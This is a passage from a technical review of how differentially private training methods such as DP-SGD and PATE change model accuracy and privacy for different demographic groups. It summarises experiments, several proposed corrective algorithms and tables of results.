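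The Adult results may have a simpler cause than large gradients. According to Demelius and colleagues, 69% of men and 88% of women in this dataset have incomes of $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would have about those accuracies. Xu and colleagues' private model was 68.7% accurate for men and 88.4% for women, and on the balanced sample it was 69.4% and 88.0% accurate. The match suggests that the private model did little more than predict the most common outcome.

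If so, each group lost the accuracy that the non-private model had gained over that simple guess. Women had less accuracy to lose because the guess was already right for most of them. Clipping may well have kept the model from learning more, but the 7.4 and 2.8 points mainly measure how predictable each group's outcomes were. They don't reliably indicate how errors would be distributed between the groups in a working private model. Demelius and colleagues trained a neural network on Adult at ε = 5, and its overall accuracy fell by less than one point.

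### How much imbalance it takes

Farrand and colleagues varied the imbalance between groups in steps. For their smile detector, they used 30,000 photographs from the CelebA dataset and reduced the share of men from 30% to 20%, 10%, 1% and finally 0.1%, or 30 photographs. At every step, half the images showed smiles, so the number of images with each label did not change.

In their introduction, Farrand and colleagues report that privacy added about 5 points to the accuracy gap even when men made up 30% of the data. When men made up 0.1%, it added 19 points at ε = 16.2 and 52 points at ε = 4.98. In their results section, however, they report that the gaps were similar at all privacy levels, including no privacy, until the share of men fell to 0.1%. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, so the experiment is strong evidence of harm only at the most extreme imbalance.

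On the dataset with 30% men, the gap stayed fairly constant during training without privacy but widened in every private run, more so under the looser budgets. Stopping private training early might therefore give a smaller gap than training to the end, with some loss of accuracy.

Esipova and colleagues used the same collection of photographs to test gender classification, comparing accuracy for people with and without eyeglasses. Glasses appeared in 12% of men's photographs and 2% of women's. At ε = 2.49, accuracy fell by 9.3 points on faces without glasses, from 95.8% to 86.5%, and by 15.7 points on faces with them, from 89.7% to 74.0%. The gap between the groups roughly doubled, from 6.1 to 12.5 points.

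### Whether tuning removes the unequal loss

In 2023 Anderson Santana de Oliveira and colleagues argued that DP-SGD need not harm fairness if developers choose training settings for the private model, instead of reusing the non-private model's settings as earlier studies had. The MNIST replication shows how much a setting such as the learning rate can matter. But Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had chosen the learning rate that gave their private model its best accuracy, and its accuracy on the eights still fell by 20 points.

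De Oliveira's team used the ranking measure AUC-ROC and did not examine accuracy. Demelius and colleagues re-analysed the published results and found that, without tuning, DP-SGD had significantly widened the AUC-ROC gap on only two of the five datasets. Tuning removed the harm on one of them, a US income dataset, but did not narrow the gap on the other, Adult.

Demelius and colleagues ran their own test at ε = 5. They trained a non-private model with its best settings, a private model that reused those settings, and a private model whose settings were tuned separately. For the separate tuning, they searched up to 384 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, activation function, optimiser and clipping bound. For the private model with reused settings, they still chose the best clipping bound.

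The comparison covered six datasets. In Adult, LSAC (bar exam results) and Compas (re-arrests), the groups were men and women. In ACSEmployment, where the task was to predict employment, they were people with and without vision difficulty. In the two image datasets, the groups were people with and without glasses (CelebA) and twos and eights (MNIST). Each cell below gives the result without privacy, then with privacy and reused settings, then with privacy and tuned settings. AUC-ROC gaps are multiplied by 100.

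| Dataset | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy gap (points) | AUC-ROC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85.6 / 84.9 / 85.3 | 11.3 / 12.0 / 11.8 | 4.8 / 4.7 / 4.7 |
| LSAC | 85.8 / 82.4 / 83.0 | 2.0 / 2.2 / narrower | 3.5 / 3.9 / 3.8 |
| Compas | 65.3 / 54.6 / 64.8 | 4.9 / 11.5 / 2.7 | 0.8 / 2.4 / 0.7 |
| ACSEmployment | 83.3 / 83.2 / 83.3 | 0.8 / 0.5 / 0.7 | 3.5 / 4.5 / 4.3 |
| CelebA | 96.1 / 93.8 / 94.4 | 5.4 / 9.1 / 9.3 | 3.3 / 8.7 / 7.3 |
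| MNIST | 97.8 / 89.8 / 91.9 | 8.8 / 33.4 / 36.3 | 0.1 / 1.2 / 1.3 |

(The paper gives the tuned LSAC accuracy gap as 9.2 points but also marks it as a significant improvement on 2.2, so the figure is probably a misprint.)

Tuning always raised overall accuracy, but its effect on the gaps, judged by significance tests, was much less consistent. In the next table, "none" means DP-SGD with reused settings did not significantly widen the gap. The other entries indicate whether tuning removed the harm, reduced it or did not significantly improve it. AUC-PR is a ranking measure that focuses on positive cases.

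| Gap in | Adult | LSAC | Compas | ACSEmployment | CelebA | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Reduced | None | Removed | None | Remained | Remained |
| AUC-ROC | None | None | Removed | Remained | Reduced | Remained |
| AUC-PR | None | Removed | Removed | Remained | Reduced | Reduced |
| Positive predictions | Removed | None | None | Remained | None | Not applicable |
| Error rates (equalized odds) | Removed | None | None | Remained | Remained | Not applicable |

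DP-SGD with reused settings widened 13 of the 18 gaps in accuracy and the two AUC measures. Tuning removed the harm in four of those cases, reduced it in four and did not reduce it in the other five. The four cases where it removed the harm were all in Adult, LSAC and Compas, where the smaller group makes up at least 18% of the data. In the other three datasets, the smaller group's share is 7% or less. Six datasets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the digit experiments, where better settings reduced the harm to a rare class without removing it.

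Whether the gap between groups widens also depends on the measure. On ACSEmployment, overall accuracy barely changed, and the AUC-ROC gap widened while the accuracy gap did not, the reverse of the result on Adult. Private training can change the ranking of cases within a small group, and so its AUC-ROC, without moving many of them across the threshold that determines accuracy.

The Compas results show how a failed model can distort all of these comparisons. With reused settings, accuracy fell to 54.6%, close to the 52% that a model would score by predicting no re-arrest for anyone. Such a model would be right for about 61% of women and 50% of men, a gap of 11 points, nearly the same as the measured gap of 11.5. The difference in positive predictions between the sexes shrank from 26 points without privacy to 5, because the model predicted so few re-arrests for either sex. Tuning restored the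 accuracy and closed most of the accuracy gap, but the difference in positive predictions returned to 27 points, so the failed model scored better on demographic parity.

These results support a weaker version of de Oliveira's claim. Reusing settings from non-private training can create a large accuracy gap that tuning easily avoids, but tuning does not reliably make a private model as fair as a non-private one. Tuning does make the outcome more predictable, because private models with similarly high accuracy also had similar accuracy gaps. Demelius and colleagues therefore expected little benefit from tuning for fairness and accuracy together.

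Their significance tests use five training runs per model and do not correct for the large number of comparisons, so a few of the entries could be due to chance.

### The privacy cost of tuning

Tuning runs use up privacy budget even if the developer discards the resulting models. Under the simplest accounting rule, k runs with a budget of ε each use kε in total. Trying all 384 settings at ε = 5 would give a total of 1,920, which is too large for the privacy guarantee to mean anything in practice.

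Papernot and Steinke (2021) proved in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that, under certain assumptions, tuning leaks only a modest amount of private information if every candidate run is differentially private. They also showed that settings chosen from non-private runs can leak private information, so reusing those settings does not avoid the privacy loss from tuning.

The formal bounds may overstate how much private information hyperparameter tuning leaks. *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning* (2024) derives a better bound for tuning DP-SGD and measures the leakage directly. Demelius and colleagues cite these measurements as evidence that tuning leaks hardly anything in practical settings, where an attacker does not control the validation process.

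Demelius and colleagues did not tune their models privately, so their ε = 5 covers training each model but not choosing between them. They expect private tuning to give similar results, even if it missed the best settings, because models with similar accuracy had similar gaps. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov likewise left repeated runs out of their privacy budgets. Nearly all the losses in these experiments therefore come with a somewhat weaker privacy guarantee than the stated ε suggests.

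### Generated faces and language models

Recent studies have extended these tests beyond ordinary classifiers. For classification, *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found, like earlier studies, that DP-SGD preserved accuracy for majority groups while accuracy for underrepresented groups collapsed.

Results are more mixed for models that generate images. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) started with an image generator trained on 100,000 computer-rendered faces. They used DP-SGD to adapt it to real photographs from CelebA, which has labels for 40 attributes, or from FairFace, which has labels for race, gender and age. They then trained classifiers on the generated faces, tested them on real ones, and calculated the percentage drop in AUC-ROC for each attribute or group compared with the version without privacy.

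If rarity were the main cause of harm, rarer groups would show larger drops. The table gives the correlation between a group's share of the data and its drop, where −1 would match that prediction perfectly. It also gives the average AUC-ROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

| Dataset | ε | Average AUC-ROC without privacy | Average AUC-ROC with privacy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 10 | 0.891 | 0.789 | −0.08 |
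| CelebA | 1 | 0.891 | 0.548 | −0.11 |
| FairFace | 10 | 0.872 | 0.595 | −0.73 |
| FairFace | 1 | 0.872 | 0.514 | 0.02 |

Only FairFace at ε = 10 shows a clear relationship between a group's share of the images and its loss of accuracy. Even there, accuracy fell by more than 20% for people aged 20 to 29 and for Latino or Hispanic people, although each group made up over 15% of the images. On CelebA, smiling was among the attributes that lost the most accuracy, despite being common. Archbold and colleagues suggest that some attributes are fragile because the evidence for them occupies a small part of the face, so little other evidence remains when noise damages it.

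The two results at ε = 1 provide little evidence about fairness because the classifiers, at 0.514 and 0.548, were close to guessing, so nearly every group had lost almost as much performance as it could. The best evidence against a simple link with rarity comes from CelebA at ε = 10, where the classifiers still worked fairly well. Each average comes from five runs that repeated only the classifier training, so the runs do not show how much the results would vary if the private generator were retrained.

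No one has yet directly measured how much private pretraining reduces a large language model's accuracy for each group. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compares VaultGemma-1B, which Google pretrained with DP-SGD at ε = 2, with two non-private models. One is the same size but from a newer family, and the other is from the same family but has twice as many parameters. Neither is an exact non-private copy of VaultGemma-1B, so differences between the models may have causes other than privacy.

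VaultGemma showed less preference for stereotypes than the other two models in tests that compared the probabilities each model gave to pairs of sentences. In one test, the sentences differed only in whether a pronoun matched the usual gender stereotype for an occupation. VaultGemma gave the stereotyped version the higher probability 50.3% of the time, compared with 58.8% and 62.1% for the other models. When grammar alone settled which person the pronoun referred to, all three scored between 61% and 62%. In tests on longer generated text, the best model depended on the dataset and the measure.

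Tenorio and colleagues also asked the models to predict incomes from Adult records, using equal numbers of Black and white people. With four balanced examples in the prompt, the largest difference in error rates between the races was 5 points for VaultGemma and 11 to 12 points for the other two. But VaultGemma was right only 54.3% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, while the other two were right 66.3% and 64.7% of the time. VaultGemma's gap may be smaller simply because it had learned to do so little.

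## Changes to DP-SGD meant to equalise the loss

Researchers have tried to correct the unequal effects of DP-SGD by changing how it clips gradients, what function it minimises and how often it draws records from each group. Some of these algorithms are designed to preserve the differences in accuracy between groups in the non-private model, as equal utility loss requires. Others are designed to narrow those differences in the private model, which can make some groups lose much more accuracy to privacy than others.

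| Algorithm | Change to DP-SGD | Aim | Group labels needed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPSGD-F | A separate clipping bound for each group | Equal accuracy loss | Yes |
| DPSGD-Global-Adapt | The same scaling factor for nearly all gradients | Less change in the direction of each step | No |
| SoftAdaClip | A smooth curve in place of the sharp clipping bound | Smaller gaps in loss | No |
| Tran and colleagues' penalty | Extra terms in the training objective | Equal excessive risk | Yes |
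| DP-IS-SGD | More frequent sampling of small groups | Smaller gaps in loss | Yes |
| ASC | Sampling and clipping that respond to each group's loss | Higher accuracy for the worst-off group | Yes |

### A separate clipping bound for each group

Xu and colleagues designed DPSGD-F specifically for equal utility loss. It sets a higher clipping bound for groups that have many long gradients. The developer chooses a base bound C₀, and each training step then has five parts:

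1. For every group, count the gradients in the batch that are longer than C₀ and those that are not.
2. Add Gaussian noise to the counts.
3. From the noisy counts, calculate s_k, the share of group k's gradients that exceed C₀, and s, the share for the whole batch. Set the group's bound to C_k = C₀ × (1 + s_k/s).
4. Clip each gradient to its group's bound.
5. Add noise scaled to the largest of these bounds, and update the parameters as usual.

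Suppose C₀ is 1 and 20% of the gradients in a batch exceed it. The bound is then 3 for a group where 40% of gradients exceed C₀, 2 for a group where 20% do, and 1 for a group where none do.

The algorithm uses counts because protecting them takes little of the privacy budget. Gradient norms have no upper limit, so one record could change a group's average norm by any amount, but it can change the counts by only 1. Xu and colleagues used ten times as large a noise multiplier for the counts as for the gradients, and the counts took up only about 0.01 of ε. To match the total ε of plain DP-SGD on the MNIST data with 500 eights, they ran DPSGD-F for 19 fewer steps out of about 12,800.

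The table gives the accuracy each group lost, in percentage points, compared with the non-private model.

| Dataset | ε | Groups | Loss with DP-SGD | Loss with DPSGD-F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all eights kept | 6.23 | Twos / eights | 8.5 / 7.2 | 3.4 / 3.6 |
| MNIST, 500 eights | 6.55 | Twos / eights | 7.1 / 68.1 | 2.8 / 4.3 |
| Adult, original | 3.10 | Men / women | 7.4 / 2.8 | 2.9 / 1.6 |
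| Adult, balanced sample | 3.99 | Men / women | 5.4 / 1.9 | 1.4 / 0.5 |
| Dutch, original | 2.66 | Men / women | 15.3 / 4.7 | 1.6 / 0.9 |
| Dutch, sample with fewer women | 3.29 | Men / women | 8.6 / 24.0 | 2.8 / 4.4 |

With DPSGD-F, the two groups' accuracy losses differed by at most 1.6 percentage points, and both groups lost less accuracy than under plain DP-SGD in every case. On the MNIST data with 500 eights, the remaining difference of 1.5 points could be chance, because the test set has about 1,000 eights, which gives a margin of error of about ±2 points.

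The paper suggests treating groups' accuracy losses as equal if they differ by no more than a tolerance such as 5 points. Plain DP-SGD also meets that standard on both versions of Adult. On the balanced sample, DPSGD-F reduced the losses, but men still lost about 2.8 times as much accuracy as women, about the same ratio as under plain DP-SGD.

Some of the improvement probably comes from larger training steps. DPSGD-F gives a group with a typical share of long gradients a bound of 2C₀, whereas the plain DP-SGD runs in the table used C₀ for everyone. The MNIST replication showed that raising the bound can have much the same effect as raising the learning rate. Plain DP-SGD with C = 3 is a fairer comparison, because the highest bound in DPSGD-F's MNIST run was close to 3. It lost 2.3 points on twos and 20.1 on eights, while DPSGD-F lost 2.8 and 4.3, so separate bounds did help the rare class.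 Xu and colleagues reported this check only for MNIST. Larger steps might explain more of the gain on Adult, where plain DP-SGD had learned little beyond the most common outcome.

They also tested a simpler algorithm that weights each record in inverse proportion to its group's size. On the MNIST data with 500 eights, twos and eights both lost 15.1 points. These losses were more nearly equal than under DPSGD-F, but much larger. On the Dutch sample with fewer women, men lost 14.2 points and women gained 2.5. Correcting for group size alone can equalise the losses when size is the main cause of the inequality, but it can overcorrect when other causes matter too.

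Later tests of DPSGD-F gave mixed results. In *What You See is What You Get*, Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022) divided the Adult data into four groups by sex and income and trained models at ε of about 0.7. The largest accuracy gap between groups was 66.0 points without privacy, 85.2 with DP-SGD and 65.7 with DPSGD-F. If privacy reduced every group's accuracy equally, the gap would not change, so this result supports the original claim. However, they could not get good overall performance from DPSGD-F on three image datasets.

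Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, tested DPSGD-F under a stricter privacy budget, ε = 1. Its accuracy on the worst-off group was 5.5% on MNIST, compared with 20.4% for plain DP-SGD, and 8.8% on CelebA, compared with 16.7%. On MNIST, DPSGD-F performed much better once ε rose above 1.

Noise in the counts may be part of the problem. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the noise on each count had a standard deviation of 8, but an average batch contained only 2.3 eights. A rare group's bound in each batch therefore depends largely on chance. If one group's bound is too high, it harms every group, because the noise in the gradients is scaled to the largest bound.

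### Changing the clipping without group labels

Unlike DPSGD-F, DPSGD-Global-Adapt doesn't require the developer to know every training record's group. Esipova and colleagues designed it to reduce direction errors from clipping. It uses a second bound, Z, which is higher than C. It multiplies gradients of length Z or less by C/Z and clips longer ones to length C. If nearly all gradients are shorter than Z, their sum keeps almost the same direction as without clipping. The algorithm adjusts Z during training using a noisy count of the longest gradients, which uses a little of the privacy budget.

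The disadvantage of uniform scaling is a weaker signal relative to the noise. In the earlier example of a ten-record batch, it gives a sum only about a seventh as long as ordinary clipping does, while the noise stays the same size. A higher learning rate can make up for the shorter step, but it amplifies the noise by the same factor. The best settings for this algorithm may therefore differ from those for plain DP-SGD.

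Demelius and colleagues retested DPSGD-Global-Adapt in October 2025. They chose it because it needs no group labels, its code was public, and it had previously given better results than both DPSGD-F and the penalty proposed by Tran and colleagues. They used the same search over training settings as in their study of plain DP-SGD, and concluded that the algorithm "may not be a robust solution with respect to hyperparameter choice". The original results therefore don't show that DPSGD-Global-Adapt will reduce disparities under other settings.

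Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz (2025), in *SoftAdaClip*, kept clipping but replaced its sharp bound with a smooth curve:

ḡ_i = g_i × tanh(C/‖g_i‖)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to its input for small positive values and close to 1 for large ones. The new gradient is never longer than C, so the usual amount of noise still protects each record. SoftAdaClip also adjusts C during training so that a chosen share of the gradients have length at most C, using a noisy count of those that do.

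The stated purpose of the curve is to preserve differences in length between long gradients, which ordinary clipping reduces to the same length. The formula preserves very little of the difference when the gradients are far above the bound, as the table shows for C = 1.

| Original norm | Norm after ordinary clipping | Norm with the tanh formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
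| 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

The curve mainly shortens gradients near the bound, by up to 24% compared with ordinary clipping. This slightly increases the relative influence of much longer gradients. When Soleymani and colleagues used the curve with a fixed C, it narrowed the gap between groups in only 6 of 13 comparisons with DP-SGD. Adjusting C without the curve gave no significant improvement either, so the benefit appears to depend on using both.

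SoftAdaClip reduced disparity by up to 87% relative to DP-SGD at ε = 8. The 87% comes from a test on Adult with a clipping bound of C = 0.01, where plain DP-SGD had nearly failed. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.01. With C = 0.1, plain DP-SGD reached 84.9% accuracy, and SoftAdaClip's average gap was 12% larger than DP-SGD's. If each algorithm uses whichever of the three tested bounds gave it the smallest average gap, SoftAdaClip's gap is about 18% smaller.

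The results on hospital data are more convincing. In a model that predicted deaths in intensive care, SoftAdaClip reduced the average gap by 53%, and accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 78.4% for DP-SGD. In a model that predicted length of stay from clinical notes, it reduced the gap by 25% and raised accuracy from 67.0% to 73.6%.

All of these are gaps in loss within the private model. Soleymani and colleagues added up losses over batches and used different batch sizes for private and non-private training, so their figures do not directly show each group's excessive risk. In their comparison with DPSGD-Global-Adapt on Adult, SoftAdaClip had a smaller gap between men and women but higher losses for both. Its losses were 0.53 for men and 0.36 for women, a gap of 0.17. Esipova and colleagues' published losses for DPSGD-Global-Adapt were 0.39 and 0.18, a gap of 0.21. The two sets of losses may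 also be on different scales, because SoftAdaClip's training loss gave double weight to people with high incomes.

### A penalty for unequal risk

Tran and colleagues left the clipping rule alone and added their two sources of excessive risk to the function that training minimises:

L(θ; D) + Σ_a [γ₁ |(g_a − g_D)·(g_D − ḡ_D)| + γ₂ |Tr(H_a) − Tr(H)|]

The sum runs over the groups, and H is the Hessian for the whole population. The developer sets the strength of the two penalties with γ₁ and γ₂. In the first penalty, g_D − ḡ_D is the part of the average gradient that clipping removes. This penalty is large if removing that part affects group a much more, or much less, than the whole population. The second penalty is large if noise in the parameters would raise group a's loss much more, or much less, than the population's loss.

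They replaced the Hessian trace with the average of 1 − Σ f_k², the part of the trace that reflects how uncertain the model's predictions are. The second penalty therefore pushes the model towards the same average uncertainty for every group. In principle, a model could satisfy it by becoming less confident about the group it handles better.

That did not happen in their test on bank marketing data, where suitable values of γ₁ and γ₂ made the excessive risks of the majority and minority groups nearly equal and reduced both substantially. The test used a small neural network with a clipping bound of 0.1 and a noise multiplier of 5.

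Tran and colleagues did not work out how to choose γ₁ and γ₂. They suggest adjusting both values automatically during training, which would use extra privacy budget. The penalties also slow training and complicate the privacy accounting. Because the penalties compare averages over whole groups, a record can influence training through those averages as well as through its own gradient, and the noise has to cover both.

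### Drawing small groups more often

Clipping limits how much each record can contribute to a batch, but a developer can increase a small group's total contribution by sampling its records more often. Kulynych and colleagues did this in DP-IS-SGD, where IS stands for importance sampling. If q_g is group g's share of the data, m is the number of groups and p̄ is the usual sampling rate, each record in the group enters a batch with probability

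p = p̄/(m × q_g)

On average, each batch then contains the same number of records from every group, and the batch size does not change. Blond men appear in 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images. With four groups, DP-IS-SGD draws each of those images about 29 times as often as uniform sampling would.

More frequent sampling weakens privacy, because each record takes part in more training steps. Kulynych and colleagues proved that DP-IS-SGD is at least as private as DP-SGD run at the highest sampling rate of any group. One very small group therefore raises the noise needed for everyone. To reach a similar ε on Adult, they needed a noise multiplier of 5 for DP-IS-SGD and 1 for DP-SGD.

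On CelebA, for ε between 2 and 12, DP-IS-SGD reduced the accuracy gap between groups by 40 to 60 points, but overall accuracy was about 8 points lower than with DP-SGD. On Adult, at ε of about 0.7, the largest gap fell to 24.6 points, but overall accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 80.2% for DP-SGD and 83.2% for DPSGD-F. Overall accuracy fell sharply on iNaturalist, where the smallest of the 13 groups had 309 of the 550,000 training images.

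The next table gives test accuracy for the four CelebA groups and, in brackets, the change in percentage points from the non-private model. The source does not state ε for these figures.

| Group | Training images | Without privacy | DP-SGD | DP-IS-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, not blond | 71,629 | 97% | 98% (+1) | 91% (−6) |
| Men, not blond | 66,874 | 100% | 100% (0) | 92% (−8) |
| Women, blond | 22,880 | 80% | 74% (−6) | 92% (+12) |
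| Men, blond | 1,387 | 42% | 29% (−13) | 85% (+43) |

DP-IS-SGD nearly equalised accuracy across groups, but the groups' changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 8 points to a gain of 43. It therefore did worse than plain DP-SGD by the standard of equal utility loss, although most people would prefer its results for blond men.

The size of that gain depends on which non-private model is used for comparison. The one in the table had memorised its training images almost perfectly. A non-private model with better regularisation (methods that discourage memorisation) reached 73% on its worst group, and one that also gave small groups more weight reached 89%. The 85% for blond men is about 12 points above the first of these and about 4 points below the second.

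Importance sampling hardly helped without privacy. The non-private version classified only 38% of blond men in the test set correctly, because the network had learned nearly all its training images with or without the extra sampling. Private training makes such memorisation harder. Kulynych and colleagues proved that the average of any measure between 0 and 1 can differ between training data and new data by at most

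(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)

If δ is negligible, this limit is about 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 points at ε = 1 and 99 points at ε = 5. The theorem therefore guarantees little at the budgets common in deep learning. The measured difference for blond men was much smaller, at 11 points, with 96% accuracy on the training data and 85% on the test data.

### Training for the worst-off group

DP-IS-SGD gives small groups more weight whether or not the model handles them badly. ASC, short for adaptively sampled and clipped worst-case group optimisation, bases the weights on each group's loss. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues designed it for the objective

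min over θ of max over λ of Σ λ_g L(θ; D_g)

where the λ_g are non-negative weights that add up to 1. The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss, so the best θ is the one that makes the highest group loss as small as possible. ASC approaches this goal in steps:

1. Start with the same weight for every group.
2. Fill a share λ_g of each batch with records from group g.
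3. Clip the gradients, using a lower bound for groups with a higher sampling rate.
4. Add noise to the combined sum and update the parameters.
5. At regular intervals, estimate each group's loss with added noise and raise the weights of groups with high losses.

The clipping bounds in step 3 give every group the same privacy guarantee for each training step, no matter how the sampling changes. The total guarantee adds up the privacy losses from all training steps and weight updates.

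Cairney-Leeming and colleagues compared ASC with DP-SGD, DPSGD-F and a simpler method that multiplies each record's loss by its group's weight before clipping. Clipping can undo much of this weighting, because it shortens gradients that the weight has lengthened. Each cell gives the worst-off group's accuracy, then the average accuracy across groups, all at ε = 1.

| Algorithm | MNIST with few eights | CelebA | Bank account fraud |
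|---|---|---|---|
| ASC | 75.2% / 86.3% | 64.4% / 75.9% | 46.3% / 57.8% |
| Loss reweighting | 62.8% / 74.7% | 28.3% / 72.5% | 44.9% / 56.2% |
| DP-SGD | 20.4% / 84.8% | 16.7% / 67.8% | 0.9% / 50.0% |
| DPSGD-F | 5.5% / 81.6% | 8.8% / 50.9% | 3.8% / 49.5% |

ASC had the best result in every column, and it did not lower average accuracy to help the worst-off group. But on the fraud task, all four algorithms did worse than a coin toss for their worst-off group. That task used four groups, defined by whether an application was fraudulent and whether the applicant was over 50. Everyone in a group therefore has the same correct answer, and a coin toss would be right about half the time in each group. On CelebA, where the groups combine hair colour with the sex that the model had to predict, only ASC did better than a coin toss for its worst-off group.

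The comparison has no non-private model, so it cannot show whether ASC equalised the accuracy loss from privacy. Because ASC is designed to maximise accuracy for the worst-off group, it would equalise the losses only by coincidence.

Privacy also limits how far any such reweighting can go. In a very long training run with a fixed privacy budget, the best clipping bound for sampling rate q approaches ξ/q, where ξ is the best bound without sampling. A group with n records supplies about qn of them to a batch, so its largest possible contribution is

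qn × ξ/q = nξ

If a developer draws a group's records ten times as often, the bound has to be ten times as tight, so sampling a group more often doesn't raise the maximum it can contribute to a step. That maximum is a twelfth as large for a group of 500 as for a group of 6,000. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues did not find this to be an obstacle in their experiments, but it could be for extremely small groups.

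### Equal accuracy with unequal privacy

DPSGD-F meets its stated ε for everyone but protects some groups more strongly. It scales the noise to the largest clipping bound, so a group with a lower bound gets more noise relative to the most that one of its records can contribute. Xu and colleagues calculate that, for a single batch, a group with bound C_k has a guarantee of (C_k/C_max) × ε, where C_max is the largest bound. With bounds of 3 for the eights and 1.5 for another digit, the other digit's effective ε would be half that of the eights.

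Xu and colleagues present this as how the algorithm equalises accuracy, since groups that lose little from privacy contribute less and get more protection. Everyone still gets at least the stated guarantee, but the group with the highest bound, which is often the one that plain DP-SGD harms most, has the weakest protection. Two groups can therefore have equal accuracy losses under DPSGD-F but different levels of privacy. If Maria belongs to a minority with a high bound, the bank's model may be as accurate for her as for other applicants partly because it reveals more about her.

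DP-IS-SGD has a similar effect. On CelebA, it draws each photograph of a blond man about 52 times as often as each photograph of a non-blond woman. The stated ε has to hold for the blond men, so the non-blond women have more protection than this value indicates.

Plain DP-SGD does not protect everyone equally in practice either. Its formal guarantee is the same for all records, but a record whose gradients are well below the clipping bound has less influence than the guarantee allows. In *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the differences with membership inference attacks. They trained hundreds of models on MNIST, each with a different random selection of images left out, and tested how often an attacker could tell from a model's loss on an image whether it had been trained on that image. They defined privacy risk as twice the attacker's accuracy,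 minus 1, so random guessing gives a risk of zero.

For one type of neural network, the risks of the most and least exposed digits differed by 4.9 points without privacy and 3.5 points with DP-SGD. The latter corresponds to a difference of about 1.8 points in the attacker's accuracy. With two older attack methods, which apply a common threshold to many images, the differences were smaller and DP-SGD did not reduce them. Whether privacy appears equal therefore depends on the attack used, much as claims about equal loss depend on how accuracy is measured.

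Yang and colleagues also found that groups with longer gradients faced higher privacy risks. They adapted the clipping bound for each group, as DPSGD-F does, but to equalise privacy risk, and the differences between groups became smaller. These two uses of group-specific clipping are likely to conflict. Raising the bound for a group with long gradients helps the model learn from that group, but it also gives each member more influence on the model, making them easier to detect. A full comparison would have to report both the accuracy loss and the attack risk for every group.

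ASC avoids one part of this conflict because its clipping bounds give every group the same formal guarantee. However, that guarantee covers only replacing one record with another from the same group, so it does not hide which group a person belongs to. In the fraud experiment, the groups depended on whether an application was fraudulent, so the guarantee did not protect that information.

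## Private ensembles: noisy teacher votes and random forests

Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) trains models on separate parts of the private data without noise, then adds noise to their votes on labels for public data. A rare group therefore avoids the clipped and noisy gradients of DP-SGD, but it can still lose accuracy because noise can reverse a close vote and because splitting the data leaves each model with few of the group's records.

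### From private records to a student model

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues introduced PATE in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016). It has four steps:

1. Split the private records into separate parts.
2. Train one "teacher" model on each part, using any learning algorithm.
3. Take public records that have no labels. For each one, count the teachers' votes for every possible label, add random noise to the counts and choose the label with the highest noisy count.
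4. Train a "student" model on the public records and their new labels, and release only the student.

Each private record helps train only one teacher. It can at most make that teacher switch its vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. This limit holds however much the record changes the teacher, so PATE doesn't need clipping. Every new label uses some of the privacy budget, but the finished student can answer any number of queries without using any more.

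The original algorithm used Laplace noise. Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, switched to Gaussian noise, which produces fewer extreme values. If there are two possible labels, the probability that Gaussian noise reverses the vote is

P(flip) = ½ erfc(gap / 2σ)

Here the gap is the difference between the two vote counts, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each count. The function erfc falls from 1 towards 0 as its input rises from zero.

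Suppose the bank divides its loan records among 250 teachers and sets σ to 40. The teachers vote on two public loan applications, one from the majority group and one from a minority. By chance, the noise on both applications is −15 for "will repay" and +20 for "will default".

| | Majority-group application | Minority-group application |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for "will repay" | 240 | 130 |
| Votes for "will default" | 10 | 120 |
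| Noisy counts | 225 and 30 | 115 and 140 |
| Label for the student | Will repay | Will default |
| Probability of a flip | About 1 in 42,000 | 43% |

The noise flips only the minority applicant's label, because the teachers' votes on that applicant were nearly tied. Group membership does not appear in the formula, so it matters only if votes tend to be closer for one group's members, for example because the teachers' training data included few of them.

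Close votes also use more of the privacy budget. When nearly all the teachers agree, a single record is unlikely to change the result, so a careful calculation can deduct less from the budget for that label. For 100 labels on MNIST, this kind of accounting reduced ε from 5.80 to 2.04. Labels for a group on which the teachers disagree therefore use more of the budget and are less reliable.

With more teachers, noise is less likely to flip the vote. With 1,000 teachers and the same vote shares, the gap for the minority application would grow from 10 to 40, and the chance of a flip would fall to 24%. But each teacher would have only a quarter as many records to learn from. With 250 teachers on MNIST, Papernot and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 83.9% per teacher, compared with 99.2% for one model trained on all the data. The noisy vote was right 93.2% of the time because different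 teachers made different mistakes. Voting can't correct a mistake that most teachers share, and they are likely to share mistakes about a rare group if hardly any of them have enough examples of it.

### PATE and DP-SGD on rare digits

*DP-SGD vs PATE* (Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues, 2021) compared the two algorithms at equal values of ε. The experiments used MNIST and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and made eights the rare class in both. PATE had 50 teachers, and every result is an average of five runs.

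| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Training images of eights | 500 | 2,500 |
| Training images of each other digit | 5,000 | Up to 5,000 |
| ε | 0.5, 5 and 15 | 5 and 8 |
| Accuracy on eights | About twice as high with PATE as with DP-SGD | Below 5% with both |

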